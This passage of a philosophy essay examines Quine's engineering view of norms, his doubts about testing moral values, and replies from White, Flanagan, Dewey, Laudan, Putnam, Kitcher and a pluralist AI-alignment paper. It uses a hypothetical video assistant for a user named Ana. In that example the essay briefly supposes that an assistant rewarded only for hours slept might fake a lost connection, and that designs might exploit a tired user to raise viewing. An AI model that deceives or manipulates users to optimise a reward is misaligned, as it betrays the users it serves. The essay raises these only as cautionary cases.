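| Objection | What a scientific epistemology supposedly can't do | Does the comparison answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | have any normative consequences | Yes |
| Evaluative | rate anything as better or worse | Yes: fMRI is a good way to find areas that are processing signals. |
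| Prescriptive | tell anyone what to do | Yes: people who want true beliefs about the future should not rely on soothsayers. |
| Hypothetical | give advice that depends on an end | Yes: both examples above do this. |
| Categorical | say what we ought to believe whatever our ends, or what is valuable in itself | No |
| External well-motivated | give advice that serves ends worth having | Only in part |
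| Internal well-motivated | show, from within epistemology, that those ends are worth having | No |

To explain the last two, Wrenn compares two sentences. One advises people who want to get the most out of their dinner to eat with friends, and the other advises people who want to get the most out of their heroin to take it with friends. Both may be true, and scientists could test both in the same way. But many philosophers would say that we have reason to follow only the advice about dinner, because enjoying dinner is a goal worth having and enjoying heroin is not. The comparison with engineering doesn't show whether prediction is a goal worth having.

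Scientists could show that prediction is useful for other things we want. Chen says that seeking truth is a crucial means to survival, since people who misunderstand their surroundings risk harm. This is a sensible reply to someone who wants to survive and can't see the point of science. But it explains the value of truth by the value of survival, and we can then ask why survival is valuable. Moore's test applies similarly here. Wrenn points out that it makes no sense to wonder whether promoting the ends of inquiry is good *for inquiry*, but we can still wonder whether those ends are good.

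Epistemologists may not have to answer that question. Engineers take for granted that bridges are sometimes worth building, and Wrenn allows that epistemologists may be entitled to take the value of truth for granted too. But that entitlement would need its own defence. He suspects Quine thought epistemology needed nothing beyond advice about means only because his own epistemology could provide nothing else.

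### Can Quine allow for purposes?

Quine's account of norms is also in tension with the rest of his philosophy. Engineers advise people who have purposes. A purpose, like a belief or a desire, is an intentional state, meaning that it is about something, such as a bridge that doesn't exist yet. Quine wanted to eliminate intentional notions from strict science and to work with physical states and observable behaviour. If he succeeds, scientists can't say that an inquirer is *trying* to predict anything, and it is hard to see how technology could be his model for norms.

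Wrenn's discussion suggests a partial answer. Hammers would make bad wings, for purely physical reasons, even if nobody ever tried to fly one. Likewise, the claim that assignment by lot leads to accurate predictions describes causes and effects without referring to anyone's purposes. But countless other facts are of this kind. Hammers are also good for driving nails and passable as paperweights, and assigning people by lot also annoys volunteers who wanted the ban. To single out accurate prediction as the end that matters, we have to mention what someone is trying to do. Quine called the testing of hypotheses by prediction "the name of the game" in science, but a game needs players with aims. So he can keep his descriptive claims, but he can't explain why these particular claims serve as norms of inquiry without appealing to people's purposes.

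### Ought we to take the means to our ends?

Suppose a researcher wants accurate predictions and knows that assigning people at random is the way to get them. To conclude that she ought to assign them at random, we seem to need the principle that people ought to take the means to their ends. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, Korsgaard (1997) observes that most philosophers accept this principle without asking what gives it authority. If it is a norm in its own right, engineers' advice depends on an "ought" that does not come from engineering.

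A naturalist could reply that the principle only describes how people work: if you show someone that an action will promote her end, she will be motivated to do it. Korsgaard (1999), in *The Myth of Egoism*, argues that such a description can't support an "ought". If I told you that you ought to see a dentist about that tooth, I would only be predicting that you would be motivated to go if you understood what a visit would do for you, not recommending that you go. Nor could anyone knowingly violate the principle, because anyone who stayed at home would count as not really wanting the end or as mistaken about the means.

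Korsgaard (1997) concludes that we can't be required to take the means to our ends unless some ends are themselves required. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, likewise says that we aren't genuinely required to take the means to an end we merely happen to desire. If they are right, Quine's norms have no authority until someone shows that prediction is an end we ought to have.

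Stephen Finlay gives a naturalist's answer in *Against All Reason?*, written between 2000 and 2003. He agrees that a principle nobody could violate is not a norm, and argues that nobody could violate the principle of taking the means to our ends, so there is no separate norm requiring it. He first works out what the supposed norm would have to be, which is that we ought either to intend the means we believe necessary or to stop intending the end. It can't simply be that we ought to take whatever means our ends require. If a man intends to give his wife a sapphire ring and can get one only by stealing it, the reasonable course is to give up the plan.

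Finlay then argues that nobody can break this rule. To intend an end is to intend to act so as to bring it about. Suppose I intend to spot the kitten on a dark floor and believe I can do so only by turning on the light. As long as I believe that, my effort to spot the kitten will be directed at turning on the light, so I already intend to turn it on. Finlay considers an apparent counterexample, a smoker who resolves never to smoke again and then lights a cigarette. He replies that the smoker has dropped the resolution, at least for the moment, or is deceiving himself about what it was. The smoker may still *wish* he would never smoke again, but that is different from intending not to.

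This is a good answer where only one means will do, but Finlay's argument doesn't cover choices between better and worse means. He admits that choosing a worse means without good reason may be irrational, and he thinks he could extend the argument to such cases, but he doesn't do so in the paper. Most of Quine's norms concern such choices. For example, researchers who let people choose their own group may still predict correctly now and then, so a researcher can intend to predict well, know that assigning people by lottery would be better, and skip the lottery because it's a nuisance.

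Quine could reply more simply by accepting Korsgaard's description of his position. When he says that researchers ought to use a lottery, he is telling them what works, and people who want accurate predictions can use the information. He doesn't need to add that they are rationally required to. But on this reply, his norms have no authority over someone who knows what works and doesn't act on it.

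### Engineering Ana's assistant

Quine's pattern fits Ana's video assistant well. Its developers can write the terminal parameter as a reward function, so they don't have to decide whether the assistant has purposes of its own. Suppose they are deciding whether the next episode should start automatically or wait for Ana to press a button. They try both designs on a few thousand users and find that with automatic play, people watch forty minutes more each night and sleep thirty minutes less. Automatic play is the better design if the reward counts hours watched, but the button is better if it counts hours slept. The developers can agree on all the results and still disagree about which reward to use.

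The developers also have to state the end in full. If the reward counts only hours slept, the best design may be one that fakes a lost connection. If they decide that the assistant must not deceive Ana, they have changed the terminal parameter and can run new experiments to find the best honest design. Each time they specify the end, they will get a factual answer about which design best achieves it, but these experiments don't justify the end itself.

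## Why did Quine think ethics was different?

Quine didn't need to defend the value of prediction because the people he was advising already wanted to predict things, but moral disagreements are often about what to want. In his one essay on ethics, *On the Nature of Moral Values* (1978), he explained how people acquire values much as he had explained how they acquire beliefs, then argued that people can't test values the way they test beliefs.

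### How people acquire values

Quine begins with a dog that ignores a turnip behind a tree. The dog may not know the turnip is there, or it may not want one. To explain what an animal or a person does, we need to know both what it believes and what it values.

*Quine on Ethics* (Alican, 2021) sets out Quine's account of where values come from. People are born liking some experiences and disliking others. They learn from experience that one sort of event tends to lead to another that they like, and in time they may come to value the first sort for itself. Quine called this the "transmutation of means into ends", and he thought moral training worked this way. Suppose a boy named Luis got a gold star every time he was in bed by nine. At first he wanted only the stars. Thirty years later nobody gives him stars, but he still feels that staying up late is a kind of failing.

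Quine found it hard to say what makes a value moral, beyond its being "somehow irreducibly social". The value someone places on a neighbour's welfare is moral, unlike the value they place on peanut brittle. He called values altruistic when they concern other people's satisfactions, and ceremonial when they concern the practices of one's society. The two overlap, since one way to care about a neighbour is to avoid violating the neighbour's customs. Alican finds it unclear whether Quine thought a person's own welfare could be a moral matter for that person. So Ana's lost sleep may not be a moral question for Ana, but it is one for Luis and for the people who design her assistant.

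Societies press people to conform in morals more than in matters of taste, so moral values vary less than tastes do. But households reward different conduct, and communities differ even more. Quine's account therefore explains both moral agreement and disagreement, without showing who is right. If Luis learns that he came to value early nights because he got gold stars for them, he needn't give up that value, just as he needn't doubt his multiplication tables because he learned them for the same reward. But he can check the tables without referring to the stars, and Quine doubted that anyone could check a moral value without referring to how it was learned.

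### Reducing one value to another

Quine did think facts could settle many disputes about values. If someone values a kind of act because it leads to something else they value, we can find out whether it does. If it does, we can justify valuing the act by the value of its result, and we need one fewer moral assumption. Quine called this causal reduction.

Luis wants Ana's assistant to refuse to play anything after midnight. Her friend Mei wants it to play whatever Ana asks for, because she thinks Ana should be free to ruin her own sleep. Suppose her reason is that people learn to manage their sleep only if nobody manages it for them. Researchers could give some people an assistant that refuses and others one that obeys, take both away after a year, and see who sleeps better. If the people who had the strict assistant sleep better, Mei's reason fails. Luis's reason could fail too, if he values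 early nights only for health and people whose assistants refuse them turn out to lie awake looking at their phones.

Now suppose Luis and Mei agree on every fact about sleep, including how much Ana needs and what each design would do to her. Mei still thinks Ana should be free to waste her evenings. She values Ana's freedom as an ultimate end, for itself and not as a means to anything else, and Luis values Ana's health in the same way. Each cares somewhat about both, but they disagree about how much Ana's freedom should count against her sleep. Causal reduction can't settle that disagreement, and Quine accepted that it has to stop somewhere. Olowoniyi's *W.V.O. Quine on Ethics and Correspondence Theory of Truth* quotes Quine as writing that there must remain "some ultimate ends unreduced and so unjustified".

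Developers can establish that Ana needs sleep, that refusing the episode would protect her sleep, and whether her freedom to choose helps her sleep in the long run. If Quine is right, they can't derive from further facts of this kind how much her freedom should count when it doesn't help her sleep.

In a dictionary entry reprinted in Patheos' *W.V. Quine on 'Altruism'*, Quine rejected the idea that all moral values can be reduced to self-interest, which nearly everyone has. We are all better off if everyone respects everyone else's interests, but any one of us may do better still by cheating while the others behave. Police and punishment reduce the temptation, but not for a cheat who expects to escape them, and the law demands only minimal generosity. Quine concluded that altruists value other people's welfare "outright and irreducibly". To get more altruism, he recommended encouraging whatever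 fellow-feeling people have, preferably while they are young, though the same method would work as well for producing bad values.

Quine's step from "unreduced" to "unjustified" needs a defence, however. Chains of reasons for beliefs also come to an end. We accept "It's raining" without deriving it from a deeper theory, and Quine thought we could rely on it because of what we see when we look out of the window. His case against ultimate ends therefore depends on whether we can observe anything comparable in ethics.

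### "Methodological infirmity"

Quine thought ethics lacked science's way of testing claims against observation, and he wrote of the "methodological infirmity of ethics as compared with science". Scientists predict an observable event and see whether it happens. If a sleep researcher predicts that a new lamp will help people fall asleep sooner and it doesn't, that counts against her theory, however much she likes it. A moral code also applies to something observable, namely what people do, but Quine wrote that we can judge an act "only by our moral standards themselves". When Luis and Mei watch the assistant refuse Ana an episode, they see and hear the same thing, but Luis approves and Mei doesn't, and what they observed is consistent with both views.

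Quine also put the contrast in terms of truth. On a correspondence theory, a statement is true if it matches the world, and on a coherence theory it is true if it fits with the other statements in a system. He thought observation gave science some claim to correspondence, while ethics had only coherence. Coherence is little help to Luis and Mei, since each could hold a coherent set of views. Quine called it a "bitter irony" that the difference between good and evil lacks the kind of objectivity that scientists achieve on useless topics.

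### Can feelings serve as observations?

Morton White, Quine's former colleague at Harvard, thought Quine had overlooked some of the evidence. Quine held that scientists test many statements together, and White wanted to include moral statements among them. In a passage quoted in *A Philosophy of Culture* (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews), White says the moralist organises both "sensory experiences and feelings of moral obligation", while the scientist organises only sensory experiences.

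Sinclair (2011), in *Morton White's Moral Pragmatism*, describes White's main example. A woman who has had an abortion accepts that it is always wrong to kill a human being and that a living fetus is one. It follows that she did something she ought not to have done, but she doesn't feel that she did wrong. White says she may respond by giving up the moral principle, the claim that the fetus is a human being, or even the logical law she used to draw the conclusion. A chemist who expects litmus paper to turn red and sees green has similar options. On this view, a feeling can count against a body of belief and lead someone to revise a factual belief as well as a moral one.

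Quine answered White in 1986, in the same reply that compares norms of inquiry with engineering. Scientists settle their disputes with what he called observation sentences, such as "It's raining", which all speakers of a language will accept or reject on the spot when they receive the same stimulation. He then considered "That's outrageous". Even if everyone would condemn the theft of a wreath on sight, people also say "That's outrageous" about acts that look innocent without the right background information. For example, a man taking a suitcase off an airport carousel outrages only people who know it isn't his. Quine concluded that "That's outrageous" isn't an observation sentence, and that emotions, unlike sensations, don't reliably follow from what everyone can see.

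White replied that this is a matter of degree. Scientists reading an instrument may say "That's green" because of a measured wavelength, and their judgment also depends on information that most people lack. Quine later accepted that adults never use an observation sentence entirely independently of their other beliefs. Sinclair thinks this leaves room for moral observation sentences, though not for the ones White wanted. In White's account, a moral principle connects what the woman sees with what she feels, so her feeling depends too heavily on her other beliefs to serve as an observation. But a child can learn much of the use of "That's bad" directly from a parent's reactions, and Sinclair considers this sentence just as observational as "It's raining".

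Sinclair may be right about how children learn "That's bad," but the sentence still can't serve as evidence in ethics the way "It's raining" does in science. If two communities teach their children to say "It's raining" on different occasions, we conclude that they mean different things by it and translate accordingly. If they differ over when to say "That's bad," they may well mean the same thing and disagree about what is bad. Children whose parents say it whenever a child is up past nine will grow up to agree at a glance that a child up that late is behaving badly, but their agreement would show only that they had the same training.

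White's view works better within one person than between two. Luis might watch Ana plead with a machine for forty minutes of television, feel ashamed of his rule, and change it, letting an experience correct a principle much as White describes. He could also dismiss the shame as softness. But feelings can't settle the disagreement between Luis and Mei when his support his view and hers support hers.

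### Testing a moral view by living it

Owen Flanagan proposed in 1982 that people can test a moral view, such as a theory of the good life, by living by it and seeing how well it works. Practice would then do for ethics what observation does for science, and people would have something besides their own values to judge those values by. Flanagan also suggested that calling an act "cruel" is closer to observation than calling it "outrageous", since people apply "cruel" more consistently.

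*On Gibson's Defence of Quinean Ethics* (Oyedola and Oyedola, 2012) sets out two arguments that Roger Gibson made in Quine's defence in 1988. Flanagan had accused Quine of inconsistency, arguing that if scientists can test only whole systems of belief, individual scientific statements don't correspond to the world any more than individual moral statements do. Gibson replied that Quine was a more moderate holist, who had said that individual observation sentences have empirical content. Gibson also argued that testing by practice is just causal reduction again, because we can observe how far a way of living achieves the end we want, but we have to supply that end ourselves.

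Gibson's second argument seems right about the dispute over Ana. Suppose the developers run the strict assistant for a year. Ana sleeps seven hours instead of five, complains every night, and never finishes a series. Luis calls this a success, and Mei calls it a failure. Olowoniyi makes the related point that people usually judge a practice by a moral rule instead of judging the rule by the practice.

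Still, Gibson's reply overlooks something that often happens when people try out a moral view. After a year Mei might no longer mind the refusals, and say she has learned that this sort of freedom matters less than she thought. But on Quine's account of training, a year of pleasant mornings may instead have conditioned her to like the rule that led to them, as the stars did with Luis. Flanagan needs a way to tell learning from conditioning, since her change of mind is consistent with both. The American pragmatist John Dewey thought people could test ends as well as means, and he would have had more to say about Mei's experience. Flanagan's later position allows for lasting disagreement. *Naturalizing Ethics* (Flanagan, Sarkissian and Wong 2016) treats ethics as part of the study of human ecology, but combines this with a "pluralistic relativism", on which more than one morality can be acceptable.

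Oyedola and Oyedola accept Gibson's criticisms of Flanagan but point out that these don't prove Quine's thesis, since someone else might find the test that Flanagan failed to find. They think Quine was wrong to compare ethics with science at all. Like Michele Moody-Adams, who argued in 1990 that moral inquiry works by getting people to examine themselves, they hold that the two have different aims and so naturally have different methods. Alican half agrees, and says Quine's comparison is "rigged" because its criteria come from science. He defends it anyway because moral philosophers have long tried to imitate scientists. A simpler defence is that Luis and Mei want an answer. Self-examination might bring them closer together, but if it doesn't, they will still lack an answer, even if ethics and science have different aims.

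### Truth without observation

Non-cognitivists hold that moral statements express attitudes and are neither true nor false. Critics disagree about whether Quine was one. In 1986 he contrasted moral judgments with "cognitive" ones, which suggests that he was. But in 1978 he had assigned ethics a coherence theory of truth, which would allow moral statements to be true. Folke Tersman read him in 1998 as a fairly conventional non-cognitivist, while Alican thinks he was committed to neither side.

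Sinclair cites Tersman's article, along with one of Flanagan's, for the objection that the debate gives observation too much importance. Many ordinary beliefs depend on information that bystanders lack, but we can often give it to them. Quine himself said that economists, sociologists and historians often have no observations to check their theories against, yet they help us understand things. So the lack of moral observation sentences is a poor reason to deny that moral statements can be true.

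This is a good objection to non-cognitivism, but it does little to help Luis and Mei resolve their disagreement. A historian who can't date a battle can usually say what sort of document would settle the question. Luis and Mei already share all their information about sleep, and neither can describe an observation that would settle how much Ana's freedom should count. Even if there is a true answer, they may have no agreed way to find it.

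In *Quine, Davidson, and the Naturalization of Metaethics*, Feleppa (2001) thinks Quine seems committed both to non-cognitivism and to its denial, and uses Donald Davidson's theory of interpretation to try to reconcile the two. Davidson held that we can't make sense of other people's words and desires unless we find them mostly reasonable by our own standards, which means sharing many of their beliefs and values. If Luis came to think that Mei wanted Ana exhausted for its own sake, he should suspect that he had misunderstood her. Even people who share all the same values, though, can weigh them differently. Feleppa argues that a similar account of moral language can combine the two views, but he doesn't think it undermines Quine's criticism of ethics. *Davidson on the Objectivity of Values and Reasons* likewise argues that Davidson's position falls short of moral realism, the view that some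 things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks.

But because Luis and Mei share so much, facts can sometimes spare them the quarrel. Suppose the developers find that most people, if the assistant asks them at eight in the evening, choose to have it stop at midnight. The assistant can then ask Ana at eight. On nights when she agrees and keeps to it, Luis is satisfied that she gets her sleep and Mei that she Makes her own decision, so nobody has to rank freedom against health. On other nights, Ana will change her mind at one and tell the assistant to carry on. Luis will want it to hold her to what she said at eight, while Mei will want it to do as she says now. The developers can't work out which of them to follow from another year of sleep data.

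## Can norms rest on human purposes?

Pragmatists judge beliefs and norms by how well they work, and deny that either needs a foundation outside practice. The American philosopher John Dewey (1859–1952) applied this view to values. Unlike Quine, who thought justification in ethics stops at ultimate ends, Dewey thought people could test their ends too, by acting on them and finding out what it takes to reach them and what happens afterwards. If he was right, norms can rest on human purposes even though any particular purpose may turn out to be a mistake.

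### Testing what we want

In "The Construction of Good", a chapter of his 1929 book *The Quest for Certainty*, Dewey separates the desired from the desirable. "Ana enjoys late television" reports a fact. "Late television is worth enjoying" is a judgment that it meets certain conditions and will continue to meet them. Dewey wrote that "the fact that something is desired only raises the question of its desirability", and that only a child tries to settle the question by repeating "I want it". He was objecting to philosophers who equated value with liking. Their view implies that all likings are equally good, but even they had to admit that some tastes are worth cultivating.

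The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* gives an example of how such a judgment works. A woman eats ice cream out of habit, gets a stomach ache, and discovers that she can't digest lactose. She could give up ice cream, take pills, or buy a lactose-free brand. She imagines each option in some detail and chooses the lactose-free brand, because it tastes just as good and pills would be a bother. On Dewey's account, her judgment is a hypothesis that switching will have certain consequences and that she will value them. She tests it by switching. If she finds after a week that she misses the old brand badly enough to put up with pills, her judgment was wrong.

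In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), Dewey argued that it is irrational to treat an end as fixed before finding out what achieving it will involve. Suppose a walker on her way to a lake comes to a deep ditch. The only log long enough to cross it is narrow at one end, she has poor balance, and a hungry-looking bear is on the far side. Learning this about the means also makes her think less of going to the lake. In Quine's causal reduction, the end stays fixed while we examine the means, but Dewey thought that examining the means often changes the end.

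Dewey thought the same about how much weight each end should get. A man who usually buys cheap, durable suits needs one for job interviews. He can't use his habits to decide how much style should count, because he formed them for other occasions. He has to look at the suits in the shop and think about what this one is for. Luis and Mei, who disagree about how much Ana's freedom should count against her sleep, may be in a similar position. Quine would say that no further argument could settle their disagreement, but Dewey would say that they don't yet know how much weight they give to either, because they have been comparing freedom and health in general. He would have them look at some actual designs.

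Dewey's view also helps us judge whether Mei learned something or was conditioned when, after a year with the strict assistant, she stopped minding its refusals. For Dewey, liking something shows that it has value only if the person still approves of it after examining how the liking arose and what it leads to. So Mei should find out how a year of pleasant mornings can train someone to like a rule. If she then likes the rule less, she was probably conditioned. If she likes it as much as before, she has some reason to trust her new opinion, though not a conclusive one, because the year may also have affected her judgment. Comparing notes with someone who spent the year with an obedient assistant would help.

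Hume's law doesn't count against any of this, as long as we are careful about what Dewey has derived. "If Ana goes to bed at midnight, she will value the results" is a descriptive prediction, and it doesn't entail that she ought to go to bed then. But Dewey also held that to judge something desirable is to make "a claim on future action", which is more than a prediction. To get from the prediction to that judgment, he needs the bridge premise that people ought to pursue what they would value after this kind of testing. He could reply that anyone who is deliberating already accepts this premise, since they are looking for a course of action they will still value after experiencing its results. That seems fair when Ana is deciding for herself, but developers who decide for her need the further premise that her tested values ought to guide them.

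### By what standard?

Critics of Dewey object, as Gibson did to Flanagan, that nobody can test an end by its results without a standard for judging those results. That standard must be either an ultimate end, which Dewey denied we need, or another end that must itself be tested.

Dewey accepted that every deliberation relies on something the person doesn't question at the time, which he called "the brute act of holding something dear". The woman with the ice cream, for example, takes for granted that stomach aches are bad. But Dewey thought she could question any such attitude on another occasion, as long as she didn't question all of them at once. Quine compared revising our beliefs to a sailor rebuilding his boat at sea, and the comparison also fits Dewey's view of values.

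He also held that the standard comes from the problem a person is trying to solve, and that people can revise their description of the problem. When a treatment fails, a doctor may reconsider the diagnosis as well as the treatment. Suppose the strict assistant refuses Ana at midnight and she starts watching on a tablet under the covers. The developers had assumed that her problem was weak will, but they might conclude that the hour after midnight is the only time she has to herself, and that the remedy is to change her evenings. Discoveries like this change people's ends. But Luis can learn about the tablet and conclude that the assistant should be stricter, and Ana's use of it doesn't show that he is wrong.

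Larry Laudan, a philosopher of science, defended a similar view of the aims of science. Sankey (1996), in *Normative naturalism and the challenge of relativism*, explains that Laudan treats rules of method as hypothetical imperatives. Karl Popper's rule against ad hoc hypotheses, which are patches that rescue a theory from a failed prediction, becomes advice for people who want risky theories, and scientists can check whether following it produces such theories. This much matches Quine's view of norms as engineering, but Laudan also wanted to explain how scientists could argue about aims. He proposed a network in which scientists can also use their theories and methods to criticise their aims. This replaced a hierarchy in which scientists settle disputes about facts by appeal to shared methods, and disputes about methods by appeal to shared aims. Under that hierarchy, scientists whose aims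 differ have nothing left to appeal to.

In *Science and Values* (1984), Laudan described two main ways to criticize an aim, which are to show that nobody can achieve it or that it conflicts with what its supporters actually do. Many eighteenth-century scientists said they wanted only theories drawn directly from observation, but some of their most successful theories relied on invisible fluids and particles. They had to give up either the theories or the aim, and eventually they changed the aim.

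Both criticisms apply to Ana's assistant. If the developers say it should never influence her, their aim is impossible, since even its silence at one in the morning affects what she does. If they say they want her to flourish but promote whichever engineers add the most viewing hours, their practice conflicts with their aim. But the company could remove that conflict by admitting that it only ever cared about hours watched. Laudan's tests can show that an aim is impossible or conflicts with practice, but a bad aim can pass both tests.

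They may also reject some good ones. *Critical Comments on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Aims* (1999) objects that an aim can be rational if we can approach it, even if we can never reach it, and that we often can't specify in advance how close would be good enough. A road-safety agency's aim of zero deaths is a reasonable example.

John Worrall used the regress to object to Laudan. To show that a method serves an aim we need evidence, and to assess the evidence we need a method. Worrall concluded that we eventually have to assert some principles dogmatically. Laudan had already proposed to stop the regress with the principle that if one way of acting has consistently promoted an end and its rivals have not, we should expect that to continue. Sankey admits that someone can ask for a justification of this principle too, but he sides with Laudan. He argues that nobody can learn from experience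 without assuming something like it, and that a naturalist can refuse to look for justification beyond the standards that scientists use.

Hilary Putnam's *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays* (2002) defends ethics by comparing it with science. Scientists choose between theories partly by their coherence and simplicity, and Putnam argues that these are values. We can't justify them without relying on them. We believe that simple, coherent theories have predicted more successfully than preachers or party committees, but we trust the records of those predictions because of the same values. Putnam thinks this circular justification is good enough. Quine complains that we can judge acts only by our moral standards, but Putnam can answer that we likewise judge theories only by our scientific standards.

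He is right that a lack of outside support doesn't by itself discredit ethics, but the comparison with science is less useful for ending a dispute. Two scientists who disagree about a theory usually share enough standards to agree on what would settle the matter, and neither could give up Laudan's principle and still do science. Luis and Mei have no such principle for deciding how much an hour of sleep is worth.

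### Purposes that everyone has

In 1993, Hilary Kornblith looked for a purpose that nobody could lack. *Inštrumentálna normativita naturalizovanej epistemológie* ("Instrumental Normativity of Naturalized Epistemology"; Nuhlíček 2022) sets out the problem he was addressing. If norms for forming beliefs are hypothetical imperatives, we need to know where the ends come from. Stephen Stich held that people use their minds for whatever they value, such as truth, happiness or prosperity, so different norms suit different people. Others have looked for a single end that all inquirers share, but "knowledge" cannot be that end, because Laudan found that scientists had used the word for everything from certainty about essences to fallible beliefs about appearances.

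Kornblith accepted that people want different things, but argued that they all have reason to want true beliefs, because accurate beliefs about the world help people get whatever they want. Ana needs true beliefs to find the remote control, and she would also need them to get to bed if she wanted to sleep instead. The norm of seeking true beliefs is still hypothetical, since it depends on people having desires, so it doesn't violate Hume's law. But nobody can escape it by saying that they don't have a particular goal.

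False beliefs sometimes help. Someone who slept badly but believes she slept well may function better that day. Kornblith can reply that we need true beliefs about a false belief's harms and benefits to know when it helps. This is a good reason to seek the truth as a general policy, but it doesn't show that each person has a reason to want the truth on every subject.

The more serious limitation is that Kornblith's norm is the same whatever the person wants. Ana's doctor and developers who intend to keep her watching until dawn both have excellent reason to want the truth about what weakens her resolve. Ana also has reason to want true beliefs, but to conclude that her assistant ought to supply them, we need a premise about what the assistant owes her.

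Dewey dealt with bad purposes by evaluating people's characters along with their desires, and he identified the good with what people of foresight and wide sympathies would want. Laughing at the victims of an earthquake may hurt nobody, but according to Dewey we are right to condemn it, because enjoying other people's suffering typically leads to cruelty, and each indulgence strengthens the habit. The developers who exploit Ana's tiredness fail his test in a similar way, because they lack sympathy, even if they have foresight.

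This answers the objection by making sympathy part of the standard, so someone without sympathy could follow the whole argument and remain unmoved. That would not have surprised Dewey, who thought that people learn what is right from the demands others make on them and from praise and blame, as well as from their own desires. He treated these as three independent sources of evidence about what to do, none of which automatically overrides the others. He therefore expected purposes to conflict, and he advised settling each conflict in its own setting rather than by a general ranking.

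### What is morality for?

Philip Kitcher, another pragmatist, tried to explain why sympathy has this role. In *The Ethical Project* (2011) he argues that ethics is a social technology that people invented to solve a problem. Our distant ancestors lived in small bands and cared about each other, but not reliably. When one of them ignored what another wanted, the band had to spend time and effort restoring peace. Kitcher calls these lapses failures of altruism. People began to agree on rules to prevent them, and bands with better rules fared better. On this account, ethics progresses when people get better at repairing these failures. The abolition of slavery was progress because slaveholders had systematically disregarded what enslaved people wanted.

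A service that takes advantage of Ana when she is most tired also disregards her wish to be fresh at nine. Kitcher can therefore count a rule against such designs as an improvement without claiming that it matches a moral reality independent of human beings.

But the function of a practice can explain why it exists without justifying it. People evolved a taste for sugar because it led them to ripe fruit, but we don't think this gives us a reason to eat sweets. Rules of conduct may also have helped bands fight their neighbours. If so, the explanation that morals arose to make us better at raiding would be as true as Kitcher's, but we wouldn't conclude that we ought to raid more effectively. To treat the repair of altruism failures as the function that matters, we have to think it is worth doing.

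A defender of Kitcher can reply that nobody decides whether to have an ethics from facts alone. People grow up under rules and revise them with others, and the problem the rules address remains, because we still live among people whose wishes we only partly share. Kitcher can present his view as a proposal to continue this work, and Hume's law doesn't apply to a proposal, because it isn't a conclusion drawn from history. The proposal does need to appeal to people who already want to live together on decent terms. Most of us do, which is a good reason to take it seriously, but this is a normative premise that we bring to the history.

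Kitcher recognises that the functions of ethics can conflict, for instance when people who have solved the original problem come to want richer lives as well. He recommends a conversation in which participants avoid factual errors and try to take account of everyone's wishes. That would improve most arguments about technology, but it might not settle the one about Ana. Although Luis and Mei both want the assistant to respond to her wishes, Luis means the wish she expresses at eight in the evening and Mei means the one she expresses at one in the morning, and the assistant can't act on both.

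### Words that describe and judge

All these accounts treat facts and values as separate things that somebody has to join. Putnam thinks philosophers have exaggerated the difference. He accepts a *distinction* between ethical judgments and others, like the one between chemical judgments and others. He objects to turning it into a *dichotomy*, in which every statement belongs on one side or the other and only the factual side is open to reason. The logical positivists, who wanted to model all meaningful language on science, relied on such a dichotomy. Putnam argues that they never had a workable account of what a fact is. They first tied facts to what people can observe, then had to loosen the definition to include facts about electrons, which people can't observe directly.

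His main example is the word "cruel". If someone asks what your child's teacher is like and you say "He's very cruel", you have criticised him, and you can't simply add that he is a very good teacher. Yet a historian can use the same word to report that an emperor's cruelty provoked a rebellion. R. M. Hare and others wanted to split words like this into a description, such as "causes great suffering", and a separate attitude of disapproval. John McDowell doubted that anyone could apply the description correctly to new cases without understanding what the people who use the word care about.

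One night, Ana's assistant reminded her four times in ten minutes to go to bed. An engineer summarised the log as "The assistant nagged her to go to bed". Whether that was nagging depends partly on whether four reminders were too many, and someone who thinks Ana needed them would say that the assistant encouraged her. On Putnam's view, we can't expect to remove all such words from a description of Ana's life and still say what happened to her.

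This doesn't refute Hume's law. Suppose we infer from "it nagged her" that the assistant did something it had some reason not to do. If "nagged" carries a judgment, the premise is already normative, and if not, the argument needs a bridge premise. This argument wouldn't have persuaded Putnam, who held that the law had always depended on Hume's theory of what facts are, and that nobody had treated it as merely a claim about which forms of argument are valid. The second claim was too strong, since Pigden and Schurz had already defended purely logical versions. Putnam's real target is the further idea that values are subjective because we can't derive them from facts, and Pigden agrees that the law doesn't support this idea.

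Putnam also gives developers a practical reason for caution. If their records about Ana contain words such as "nagged", "wasted" and "relapsed", somebody has already made many of the value judgments, perhaps without noticing, even if the developers think they are only collecting facts and will choose an objective later.

### Living with disagreement

Some AI researchers have taken up pragmatism directly. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) take the title of *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing ... quilt* from the pragmatist Richard Rorty, who said moral progress is more like sewing a quilt than "getting a clearer vision of something true and deep". Most of them work at Google DeepMind, though they write in their own names. They argue that much research on AI alignment assumes, without stating it, that rational people with enough time and information would converge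 on the same values. They compare this assumption to Euclid's parallel axiom, which geometers can replace without contradiction, and ask what alignment would look like without the assumption.

They give two reasons for dropping the axiom. First, many disagreements persist even among people with plenty of education, information and time to think. Second, a developer who tries to build in the one correct set of values may coerce everyone who holds different ones. They would therefore replace the question "How do we align AI with human values?" with "How can we live together?" People with different values already live together through courts, legislatures, traffic laws and habits of compromise, none of which requires them to agree about what is good.

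Leibo and colleagues propose four principles for the design of AI systems:

- Give a system enough information about its setting to tell what is appropriate there. A joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant may be unacceptable from technical support.
- Let communities shape the norms of the systems they use, within limits set by the wider society.
- Keep updating the system's behaviour in response to approval and disapproval.
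- Divide authority over these norms among users, developers, platforms and regulators, so that no single body decides everything.

Luis and Mei might accept this. His household could have an assistant that stops at midnight and hers one that never refuses, while a regulator forbids both assistants to lie about the connection. Luis and Mei would no longer need to agree about freedom and health in general, but they would still disagree about Ana, who has only one assistant. If Ana chooses the settings herself, the earlier problem returns, because she wants different things at different times and has no legislature to settle the conflict.

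The authors expect readers to accuse them of relativism. They reply that a quilt needs sound stitching whatever its pattern, and that researchers can study rigorously which institutions keep disagreements from turning into destructive conflict. As in Quine's engineering, the norms serve a stated end, here peaceful coexistence. That end is widely shared, but it isn't always enough. The authors list coercion and inertia among the things that hold societies together, and a society in which a mistreated minority has stopped complaining may be very stable. To call it a failure we need a further norm, such as fairness. The authors treat such norms as useful principles that particular political systems defend, not as timeless truths. Someone can accept this and still ask why we ought to defend them. The fact that people keep disagreeing also doesn't imply that we ought to manage their disagreements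 and stop trying to resolve them. The authors recommend managing them because they think it will work better, which is a reasonable way for pragmatists to supply a bridge premise.

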